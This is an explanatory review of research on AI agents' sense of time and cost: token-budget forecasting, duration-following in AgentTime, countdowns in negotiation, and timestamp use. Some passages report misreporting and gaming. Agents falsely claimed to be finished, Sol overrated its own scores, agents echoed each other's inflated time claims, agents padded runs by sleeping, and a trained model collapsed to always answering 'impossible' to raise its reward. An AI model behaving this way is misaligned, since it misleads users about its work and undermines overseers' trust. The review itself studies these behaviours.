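Better mid-run estimates of cost are also possible. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for 90% ranges, which contained the outcome 52.7% of the time when given before the start and 77.0% of the time when given during the run. The trained predictor's ranges contained it 91.2% of the time but were about 60% wider. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the predictor's estimates of the remaining token count were off by 80,000 on average, compared with 126,000 for the agent's own estimates.

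### Why a meter would not be enough

For Sokoban and Search-R1, Lin and colleagues gave their agents a prompt that listed the tokens used in each completed turn and the total limit, so the agents could subtract to find how much was left. The agents' errors therefore arose because they misjudged how many tokens the rest of the work would take, and a meter that shows only past use would not correct them.

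The summary may still have helped. Lin and colleagues didn't run the same test without it, so their results can't show how much worse the agents would have done if they had also had to work out their past use.

The agents could have turned the summary into a forecast by assuming that the rest of the run would cost the same per turn as the part already completed. In Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed, Lin and colleagues compared the midpoints of the agents' ranges with exactly this calculation:

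remaining use = (use so far / turns completed) × total turns − use so far

If the agent has spent $200,000 after 4 of 11 turns, it has averaged $50,000 per turn, so a straight-line projection gives a total of $550,000, with $350,000 still to spend. For storage, the agents' estimates were more accurate than this projection at most stages, especially early on. For cost, the results were mixed, and the projection was often just as accurate.

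The difference may come from how the simulation begins. The warehouse starts empty, and goods take weeks to make and ship, so early storage use is a poor guide to later use. An agent that has read its own orders knows that the stock is coming. The agents evidently did more than multiply an average when they estimated storage, but a simple calculation in the harness could often have estimated how much more money they would need.

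### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the harness ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible". Their headline result is that this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied greatly from task to task:

| Tokens saved on failing runs | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
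|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Sokoban | 30.5% | 10.8% | 27.9% | 48.0% | 12.8% |
| SWE-bench | 19.5% | 29.1% | 45.2% | 50.7% | 7.0% |
| Warehouse | 90.9% | 41.9% | 74.3% | 70.5% | 85.4% |
| All four | 64.1% | 28.2% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 38.8% |

Two things partly explain how the savings can be this large when alarms come only in the last fifth of a run. First, the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later. Second, much of the saving comes from Warehouse, where the failures are artificial. The agents originally ran the business with no cash target, and Lin and colleagues later added targets and limits chosen so that half of the recorded runs would miss them. The models therefore had to predict whether a run would happen to meet conditions that the agent had never been trying to meet.

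The Warehouse savings also came with many false alarms. GPT-5.2 answered "impossible" 176 times on the 64 runs that did meet their conditions. With ten estimates per run, the rule would have stopped at least 18 of those runs, and probably far more. To save 90.9% of the tokens on failing runs, GPT-5.2 must have answered "impossible" almost immediately on those runs. But its feasibility score at the first turn was 35.0%, barely above the 33.3% it would get by giving the same answer every time. It seems to have answered "impossible" at the start of nearly every run, including those that would succeed, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of at most 4.2 points.

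The SWE-bench results are more encouraging. Each of the five models made 512 estimates, and none raised a false alarm. Some of the correct alarms may have been easy, though, because the token budget was the median for each set of runs. A long run could exceed it well before it ended, and the model could then answer "impossible" just by comparing two numbers in its prompt. Each model also had only 18 to 40 failing runs.

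None of these savings figures subtracts the tokens spent asking for an estimate at every turn. On a puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens, asking could use more tokens than it saves. In a live run, the agent or a separate controller would also need to act on the alarm.

A developer worried about false alarms can set an acceptable rate in advance. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a separate monitor watches coding runs, with a fixed limit on the share of successful runs it may wrongly stop. The method also restarts the stopped runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that this method saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens with a 5% limit. The same paper discusses a weakness that could affect any such alarm, including the "impossible" answers in BAGEN. A monitor may recognise hard tasks without being able to tell a good attempt at a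 task from a bad one.

### Training a better estimator

Lin and colleagues tried to train the ability into a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a simplified Sokoban with one box. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 794 example prompts with correct answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and received a reward for good ones.

Before training, the model judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of test cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Supervised training alone raised this to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the answer format. A score so far below chance does suggest that many of the original answers were unusable, but the model may also have learned something specific to these puzzles from the training examples.

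Accurate ranges were harder to teach. The untrained model's ranges contained the amount actually remaining in 10.5% of the feasible cases. After both kinds of training, the best version reached 47%, and the midpoint of its range was typically off by 28%.

The 47% applies only to the models that had both kinds of training on Sokoban, though it is sometimes described as a ceiling. Models with supervised training alone gave ranges that contained the true value about 90% of the time when the ranges in their training examples extended 1,000 tokens either side of it. Such ranges are too wide to be useful in a task with a 2,500-token budget, and their midpoints were typically off by 170%. The difficulty was producing ranges that were both narrow and correct.

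Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage failed. In two attempts, the model ended up answering "impossible" every time, probably because of the reward scheme. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, so on a test set with half the cases impossible, always giving that answer earned an average of 0.1, compared with 0.021 for the untrained model's mix of answers. Answering "impossible" was therefore an easy way to raise the reward, and once the model stopped giving ranges, it couldn't learn that a good one earned up to 1.8. In a third attempt, the model learned to give single numbers instead of ranges. It judged feasibility correctly in 90.5% of cases, so reinforcement learning could apparently teach that part on its own.

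Results on the other tasks were uneven. With both kinds of training, the 7B model's ranges contained the true value 78.5% of the time for cost in Warehouse and 56.7% of the time on Search-R1. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, it produced a correctly formatted answer only about half the time and gave no ranges that could be scored, so this method did not produce a usable estimator for coding. Training also transferred poorly between tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. A developer would probably have to train such an estimator separately for each type of task.

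## Can an agent work for a requested length of time?

A user who will be away for an hour might tell an agent to keep improving a program until they return. To follow this instruction, the agent has to check a clock now and then, compare the reading with the request, and find useful work until the hour is up. It doesn't have to forecast how long the task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call this ability to work for a requested length of time *duration-following*.

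Agents have often stopped well before their available time ran out. *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents try to reproduce AI research papers, reports that models tended not to use their full time. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents up to ten hours to improve a language model by further training, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three. In both tests, agents were free to stop when they judged their work complete. But directly asking agents to use the full time may not help much. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of machine-learning tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 were prompted to use a budget of twelve hours but used far less on average.

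### The design of AgentTime

To test directly whether agents can work for a requested time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, coding, desktop work, document editing and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was typically four times the previous one, so an exam question might have requests for 75 seconds, 5 minutes and 20 minutes. The shortest could be too short for the task, and the longest could leave time to spare. Requests went up to 60 hours, but only four tasks had any above 8.3 hours.

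Each task was unchanged except for an added instruction to work on it "for a full" number of minutes or hours and to complete it as well as possible in that time. Agents that stopped early were not told to continue. A hidden cutoff ended 41 runs that reached twice the longest time requested for the task. The timer ran outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent worked, so the agent could not see or change the recorded time.

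Each agent ran in its maker's harness at maximum reasoning effort. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 used Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra used Codex. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests newer versions of Fable and Astra on other tasks.

Both harnesses let the agents call tools that return the time, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko supplied a clock for the exam questions, where the agents had no other tools. But the agents had to decide to check the time, since no message showed how much was left. AgentTime tests whether an agent checks a clock and acts on the reading, and an agent can score well without any internal sense of time. It also does not measure the "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent runs.

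### How closely the agents kept time

The three agents differed greatly over 1,991 runs:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Ended earlier | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Ended later | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical deviation | 1.18× | 1.77× | 2.86× |
| Within-task slope | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer | 12.1× | 5.0× | 1.9× |

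The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factor by which runs missed the request. A 30-minute run and a two-hour run both miss a one-hour request by a factor of 2. With Fable's typical deviation, a one-hour request would produce a run of about 21 minutes or nearly three hours.

The slope measures how strongly an agent's runtime responds to the request. If the request for the same task grows by some factor, then

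growth in runtime = (growth in request)^slope

A slope of 1 means that runtime grows in proportion to the requested length, and a slope of 0 means that the requested length has no effect on runtime. At a slope of 0.90, a request 16 times longer makes the run about 12.1 times longer (16^0.90). The run is about 5.0 times longer at a slope of 0.58 and about 1.9 times longer at 0.24.

One computer-aided design task shows the difference. Asked to work for 5, 20 and 80 minutes, Astra worked for 5.2, 20.6 and 80.8 minutes, Sol for 10.0, 20.3 and 80.8, and Fable for 13.4, 15.6 and 20.4. This was typical of Fable, which ran long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest.

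Ofengenden and Andriushchenko explain Fable's pattern by saying that it mostly works for as long as the task seems to need. This is simpler than attributing the pattern to a bias like people's tendency to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. The exception was open-ended work, where an agent can always optimise or build more. Fable's slope was 0.77 on the five open-ended benchmarks and 0.16 on the other thirteen.

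An agent can have a high slope and still keep time poorly. On one programming-contest task, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its runtime grew slightly faster than the request, which gives a slope just above 1, but it never used more than 41% of the requested time. Fable evidently responded to the request, but either misjudged the time or decided it had done enough.

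The transcripts suggest that agents overrun short requests partly because they check the clock too late. Fable tends to reason first, then counts the requested time from its first clock reading. In one run, asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself against the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes. It had no timestamp from the start of its work, and an agent could avoid this mistake by checking the clock before doing anything else.

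Even an agent that checks the time at once can't stop itself partway through a long stretch of reasoning or a slow tool call. If it has used 60 of 75 seconds and its next step takes 25, it will finish 13% late. Most of Astra's 247 misses look like this. Of these, 226 were overruns, typically of around 15%, and 167 of the overruns were on a task's shortest request. The 5% band allows less than four seconds either way on a 75-second request but three minutes on a one-hour request, so the share of runs on time understates how well Astra followed short requests.

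Each agent made only one attempt per task and duration, so any single run is weak evidence. The average differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from only one wording of the request and one level of reasoning effort. Maximum effort may make short durations harder to meet, because the model reasons for longer before it acts.

### Does the difference come from the harness?

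Sol and Astra used the same harness, so the gap between them must come mainly from the models. Fable used a different harness. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 agentic tasks, with requested times of up to 80 minutes. They compared 98 runs per model in each harness.

| Within-task slope | Claude Code | Codex |
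|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model within a harness changed the slope by about 0.7, while moving a model to the other harness changed it by about 0.15. Even in Codex, Fable did not come close to Astra's results, ending only 1 of its 98 runs on time, so the harness does not explain the difference between them.

Fable's runs were typically 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. On the exam questions, it wrote more in Codex but did not answer more accurately. When asked to work for 4 or 5 minutes on coding tasks, it took 21 to 51 minutes in Codex and 9 to 13 in Claude Code. The harness affected how long Fable worked but had little effect on whether it adjusted its working time to the request.

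The swapped runs also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, which could have affected their speed. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated some of Fable's original runs through OpenRouter, its slope moved by only 0.06, but its typical deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95, about as much as it fell when the harness changed. The slopes are therefore better evidence than the deviations. The share of runs on time is even more sensitive, and Astra's fell from 61% to 27% in Claude Code, mostly because runs went slightly over. A developer who needs runs to end on time would have to test the whole set-up.

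The model matters more, but that doesn't explain why the models differ. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training that rewards following duration instructions could produce the ability, but their experiments don't test this.

### Keeping time without working

An agent asked to work for an hour can reach that duration by working for ten minutes and waiting for fifty. To see how often this happened, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used transcripts to classify 158 Astra runs. In 14 (9%), Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. In another 74 (47%), it went back over earlier work.

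The 158 runs included exam questions and runs that ended early or late. Astra slept in 14 of its 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks (29%), re-checked earlier work in 24 and was still working in 11. A run counted as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time agentic runs. Fable was still working in all four of its own, but four runs are far too few to conclude that it uses its time better. The Astra and Sol samples are also small and come mostly from three benchmarks.

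Counting sleep commands misses other ways of passing time. Asked to spend 75 seconds on one exam question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then checked the clock repeatedly until the time was up. It is harder to tell whether re-checking an answer is only passing time, since it sometimes finds a mistake. But every extra step uses tokens, while an agent that sleeps through fifty minutes of a requested hour in one command uses almost none. A user who pays by the token might prefer the agent that sleeps, as long as it doesn't imply that it worked for the whole hour.

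Sometimes an agent sleeps because its task requires waiting, not to pad the run. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on long-running monitoring tasks, where they have to wait for something to happen. An agent may also have to wait for a test suite or a training job to finish.

### Did longer requests improve the results?

Each agent scored the same on the longest request as on the shortest for nearly two thirds of tasks, although the longest request was typically 16 times as long. Astra's runs became about 12 times as long, and its score rose on 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%, so it must have fallen on about 13%. If chance caused those falls, it probably caused a similar number of the rises, and the extra time would have helped on only about a tenth of tasks.

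Some of the falls may have been real. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined when coding agents first reach a correct fix and how long they keep working afterwards. In its main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct version. The agents spent most of those steps on verification and exploration, and their later edits sometimes broke the fix.

The AgentTime tasks also left limited room for extra time to improve scores. Astra answered 96% of the questions in one science set correctly across all three durations, so more time could hardly raise its score. No agent averaged above 11% on a set of web-research tasks, presumably for reasons other than time. On one desktop task, however, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

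Longer runs correlated with higher scores within each set-up in *PostTrainBench*, but they may have lasted longer because they were already going better. *PaperBench* tested the effect of running longer by removing the agents' ability to stop early and prompting them to work step by step. Scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini rose considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from scoring above o1 to scoring below it, which the paper attributes to prompts that suited OpenAI's models better. Because the prompt and the stopping rule changed together, the higher scores can't be attributed to the extra running time alone.

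### Forecasting is a separate skill

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked each agent to forecast how long it would take on the tasks, and compared the forecasts with separate runs that had no requested duration. Like the earlier models tested on short tasks, the agents mostly guessed too high. The forecast exceeded the actual time in 83% of cases for Sol, 66% for Astra and 63% for Fable. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

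Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it missed requested durations by a factor of only 1.18. An agent working to a requested duration can adjust each time it checks the clock, but it can't revise a forecast made in advance. The agents also rank differently on forecasting, where Fable was the most accurate of the three, with a typical error factor of 2.6.

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to actual runtimes. On the same kind of slope, where 1 means proportional growth, Fable and Sol scored 0.89 and Astra 1.12. Sol's main problem was that it consistently overestimated by a factor of about three. Results were less encouraging in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs from compiled versions. Both forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every program, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus looked fairly accurate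 only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were much too long.

Forecasting may not have improved as much between these studies as the slopes suggest. The full set of tasks ranges from exam questions to research projects, and a model can tell those apart far more easily than it can tell one program from another. Giving two newer models documentation and a sandbox before they forecast the program tasks didn't consistently make their forecasts more accurate, and Sol's got longer.

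### What remains when the time cues are gone

When an agent finishes a task, its transcript contains many indications of time. Test reports give durations, such as "Finished in 2.34s", and file listings, version histories and build logs include dates and times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such cues in every transcript they examined, and many agents searched their own transcripts for them.

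To find out how much the agents relied on these cues, they took finished runs of 23 tasks without requested durations and asked each agent how long its run had taken. They repeated the question under five conditions:

1. The agent had its finished session, its usual tools and a tool that returned the elapsed time.
2. It had the session and its usual tools.
3. It had the session but no tools.
4. The model received a reconstructed transcript outside the harness.
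5. The model received that transcript without timestamps and other explicit references to time.

With the elapsed-time tool, the agents' estimates were almost exact. They changed little across the next three conditions, so the agents didn't need a clock when the record already contained times. When the researchers removed the time cues, Sol's typical error grew fivefold, from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. Astra's grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6. For a ten-minute run, a factor of 1.07 is an error of less than a minute, while a factor of 5.38 means an estimate of about 2 or 54 minutes.

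The agents seem to have worked out elapsed time mainly by reading it, and these results show no sign of an internal clock. This fits Garikaparthi's argument that a model has no bodily memory of how long similar actions took.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret. The last condition also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, and most of the error came from ten science questions, where reasoning is nearly all the work. The models may have lost evidence of how much work they had done, as well as when they did it. In 29 of its 46 answers, Astra at first declined to give a number and gave one only when asked again. The paper is also inconsistent about these runs. Its introduction describes the questions as padded to a requested time, but its methods describe runs with no requested time.

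Without the science questions, the errors were much smaller, at 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The agents could still make a reasonable estimate from the visible work. In a preliminary study with Claude Code, a simple count of events in the transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91, slightly better than the agents' own estimates at 0.86. An earlier post on the project, *your agents are not time aware*, claimed that the agents kept some sense of time beyond what the transcript's length gave them, but the later paper says that these correlations cannot establish this.

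The post also describes agents that took their time estimates from one another, so several agents that agree about the time may all be relying on one guess. In AI Village, where several agents work together on computers, an agent that had seen another's estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

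### What should an agent do when it finishes early?

An agent that thinks it has finished should check, because agents are often wrong about this. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and only about a fifth reached the action limit. Of the final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that Sol scored itself in the mid-90s on several programs that actually scored below 50%.

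A spare half-hour is therefore useful if the agent spends it comparing the result with the original request, running tests it skipped or looking for cases it missed. It should first save a copy of the working version, because agents often keep editing after they have a correct answer. The agent could also use the time for a fresh attempt. Agents in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* finished early, so the researchers could fit several runs into six hours and keep the best. Single runs improved as the time limit rose, but the best of several runs gained little from limits above three hours.

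If the agent has nothing useful left to do, it should return the result and tell the user that it finished early. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call for candour about how agents spend their time. They caution that stopping early or sleeping is not evidence that an agent is evading oversight. Outside investigators have reported agents that tried to find out when their runs would end, which is different from following a user's request.

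Whether returning early counts as a failure depends on what the user meant. "Work for an hour" can set a limit the agent must not exceed, a target it should work for at least as long as, or both. AgentTime specifies a "full" period, which sets both a target and an end point, and the typical deviation counts running over and stopping short equally.

The results look different if the requested time is treated only as a maximum. With a 5% tolerance, Astra stayed within the limit in 66% of runs, Fable in 59% and Sol in 52%, which puts Fable ahead of Sol. Treated as a minimum, the requested time was met in 97% of Astra's runs, 87% of Sol's and only 45% of Fable's. The maximum matters to a user with a train to catch, and the minimum to one who wants an agent to keep optimising overnight. For an exam question, most users would presumably want the answer as soon as it is ready. "Stop by three o'clock,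 or earlier if you are done" and "keep looking for improvements until three o'clock" are both clearer than "work for an hour".

A limit can also influence an agent that never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, told a Claude Opus model that it had eight hours instead of four. The model's score on an aircraft-design task rose by 14.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7), although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. No run reached its limit, so the two conditions differed only in the stated limit. Opus read the deadline early and paced its work to fit. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for the same time on that task and earned the same score whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

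## Does telling an agent the remaining time change what it does?

The agents in AgentTime had to decide to check the time, and some checked too late. A harness can instead write the time into the context at every step, which often changes what agents do. It is less clear that they act on the time they are given, because in one experiment a fixed reminder to hurry worked better than a countdown.

### Negotiating against a countdown

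In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents running the same model negotiate a job contract. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had to settle seven issues, including salary, holiday and start date. Each agent had a private table of points for every option and an outside offer worth 4,500 points if it walked away. The two sides mostly wanted opposite things but cared about different issues, so both could gain by trading one issue for another.

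Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Every message used up the time the model took to respond plus the time it would take to say the message aloud at 150 words per minute, so speaking a 100-word message took 40 seconds. The agents had no clock to consult. In one condition, they learned the limit once, at the start. In the other, they also saw the remaining time before each reply, in the form "137 seconds left".

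Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT when the experiments began in late 2025, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit only once, and in 97 of 300 with the countdown. The number of deals per hundred negotiations rose from 0 to 8 at the shortest deadline, from 1 to 33 at the middle one and from 11 to 56 at the longest.

The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered, but it made them more willing to accept offers. The first offer was worth almost the same combined points to the two sides in both conditions, and the total number of words was also similar (627 without the countdown and 634 with it). After adjusting for the deadline and for how good each offer was for the agent receiving it, Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 6.38 times as high with the countdown.

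The effect did not depend on the artificial speaking time. When Sehgal and colleagues removed it and shortened the deadlines to match, a countdown raised the share of pairs reaching a deal at 30 seconds from 1% to 84%. With or without a countdown, almost no pair reached a deal at 15 seconds, and every pair did at 120 seconds or more. A countdown therefore matters most when the deadline is tight but still leaves enough time for a deal. In a harder scenario, in which a start-up hires an animator, 12 of 300 pairs reached a deal with a countdown at the three longest deadlines, and none did without one. This difference is in the same direction, but there were too few deals to show much.

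### Were the agents simply bad at bargaining?

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the closure rate was 4% because the agents couldn't agree on a contract in so short a conversation. They replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total and kept everything else the same. GPT-5.1-chat-latest then closed 98% to 100% of deals. In the five negotiations that failed, one agent had deliberately taken its outside offer.

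Under the time limit, the agents without a countdown had exchanged 6.7 messages on average. Here, five messages were enough for a deal in 99% of cases, so the agents evidently could agree in that many messages but failed to do so when the limit was in seconds.

This doesn't prove that losing track of time was the whole problem. An agent can count messages in its own record, but a message limit also makes the decision easier. On the last message, refusing the offer clearly means losing the deal. With a limit in seconds, no message is obviously the last. The agents' messages averaged about 93 words, or 37 seconds of speech, so an agent told "40 seconds left" has to work out that a counter-offer would probably leave no time for an answer. Sehgal and colleagues therefore treat the message limit as a diagnostic comparison, not a perfectly matched one.

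### Missing information or missing urgency?

The agents without a countdown knew the speaking rate and could see every message. At 2.5 words per second, their 627 words came to about 250 seconds of speech, out of an average limit of 300. They could therefore have worked out roughly when time was running short, although they couldn't see how long the models took to respond.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether agents would do better if told to make this calculation. They instructed agents to estimate the number of words exchanged, divide by 2.5, subtract the result from the limit and choose a strategy accordingly. In a separate batch, they repeated the original limit at every turn, without saying how much time was left, to test whether agents only needed a reminder of the deadline. They reran the two original conditions in each batch because results had shifted since the first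 experiments.

| Deals closed | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Batch testing the reminder** | | | |
| Limit stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Original limit repeated every turn | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Countdown | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| **Batch testing the calculation** | | | |
| Limit stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Agent told to estimate the time left | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
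| Countdown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

Repeating the time limit gave GPT-4.1 about a quarter of the improvement that the countdown did, GPT-5.1-chat-latest about a fifth, and GPT-5-mini none. Forgetting the deadline is therefore at most a small part of why the models do worse without a countdown.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when told to estimate the time than when given an accurate countdown. The instruction gave the agents no new information, and this model's estimates must have been less accurate than the countdown, since the formula leaves out the time spent generating text. Missing information therefore can't have been the main obstacle for this model. It could estimate the time well enough, but until told to, it either didn't do so or didn't act on the estimate.

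GPT-4.1 gained less from its own estimates than from the countdown, and GPT-5-mini gained nothing. When Sehgal and colleagues repeated the GPT-5-mini test without the speaking time, the instruction to keep time cut closure at the three deadlines from 98%, 98% and 95% to 21%, 52% and 60%. The calculation may have used too much of the time it was meant to track. GPT-5-mini already wrote about 1,500 reasoning tokens per message without the instruction, and closure fell less at longer deadlines. Sehgal and colleagues show only that the speaking time can't be the sole cause.

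Another experiment with GPT-5.1-chat-latest replaced the countdown with the same line at every turn: "Deadline approaching--act with urgency." The agent closed more deals with this line than with the countdown, and the difference was significant at 360 seconds and across the three deadlines together. A cue to hurry was therefore enough to increase deals, even though it didn't tell the agent how much time was left.

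That suggests the countdown worked partly as a cue to hurry, which would explain why agents accepted offers they would otherwise have turned down. The number itself may still have mattered. It would help to test agents with a false countdown, such as "200 seconds left" when only 40 remained. If they held out for a better offer, they would be using the number. If they closed the deal anyway, any message about time might have the same effect.

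The urgent wording also succeeded partly because all three deadlines were tight for this model, which meant almost any push towards agreement raised the score. With an hour to negotiate, an agent that receives the same line at every turn might settle too early and give up points.

### Why the countdown helped some models and not others

Sehgal and colleagues ran the original comparison with ten model configurations, and the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five. The number of messages each pair exchanged largely separates the large effects from the small ones.

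| Model | Messages per negotiation, no countdown | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 6.7 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 1.9 | 0% | 3.0% |
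| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 3.2 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 0% | 0% |

The six configurations with fewer than 3.5 messages almost never closed a deal, with or without a countdown. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B used up their time on reasoning, at about 1,800 and 2,500 tokens per message. GPT-5.1 used up its time on long messages, which averaged 216 words, or 86 seconds of speech. The countdown shortened them only to 202 words, or about 80 seconds, so GPT-5.1 barely adapted to the remaining time it was shown.

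Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have failed mainly because it negotiated poorly. But its messages were also long, and the test with a message limit covered only GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so for the other models, poor bargaining cannot be separated from poor use of time. Qwen3-8B without reasoning is the real exception, because the countdown made no difference overall even though the model had time for plenty of messages and closed nearly a third of its deals. Sehgal and colleagues could not explain this result.

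There was no human comparison either. People who hear a four-minute limit once and then start haggling might also run out of time.

### Timestamps and out-of-date information

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a test in which the right response to a timestamp is sometimes to act and sometimes to do nothing. This tests an agent's use of time more strictly than a negotiation that is running out of time, where hurrying is nearly always right. In TicToc, the agent has already looked something up when the user asks a related question, and it can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. It needs to refresh a share price from three hours ago, but it doesn't need to refresh an airline's baggage rules from three minutes ago.

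Cheng and colleagues prepared 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, with three versions of each that varied how long the user had been away. The gaps were about three seconds, three minutes or three hours for fast-changing information, and three minutes, three days or three months for the most stable. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

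Each of the 18 models received a score that averages two figures: the share of cases needing a new lookup in which the model made one, and the share of the other cases in which it didn't. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, as expected, since the three versions of a conversation then looked identical. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but none exceeded 65%, even though the cases that human judges disagreed on had been removed.

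Timestamps made most models call the tool more often, whether or not people wanted a new lookup. The timestamps seem to have worked partly as a general cue to check again, much as the negotiators responded to a general cue to hurry.

When Cheng and colleagues added the elapsed time in plain words, such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most 4%. Trouble subtracting one date from another therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when similar amounts of time had passed, so they may have been judging the age of information by how many messages had followed it.

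Six Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning. Only 1% to 3% of these texts mentioned a timestamp, and 9% to 16% contained any word about time. A model can use information without mentioning it, but these low rates and the scores together suggest that the models mostly ignored the timestamps. The smallest models also sometimes failed to act on their own reasoning. In 61% of its unnecessary tool calls, Qwen3-1.7B had reasoned that it should answer directly.

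A general reminder to be aware of the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples of when to refresh helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially, but did little for most of the others.

Cheng and colleagues had more success with preference training, in which a model sees a preferred and a rejected response to the same situation and learns to favour the preferred one. They trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26, where all five improved greatly. The test scenarios were new to the models, so they had not just memorised which subjects go out of date. But the researchers generated all the conversations and time gaps in the same way, so the gains might be smaller in ordinary use.

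In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) also found that a small model can learn to use a reading of elapsed time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose from a fixed set of actions. The correct choice depended on how much time had passed, for example on whether stored data had expired or a background job had finished. With the elapsed time in the prompt, the trained model chose correctly in 98.9% of cases. A version that received the time through a signal fed directly into the network, rather than in the prompt, reached 93.1%.

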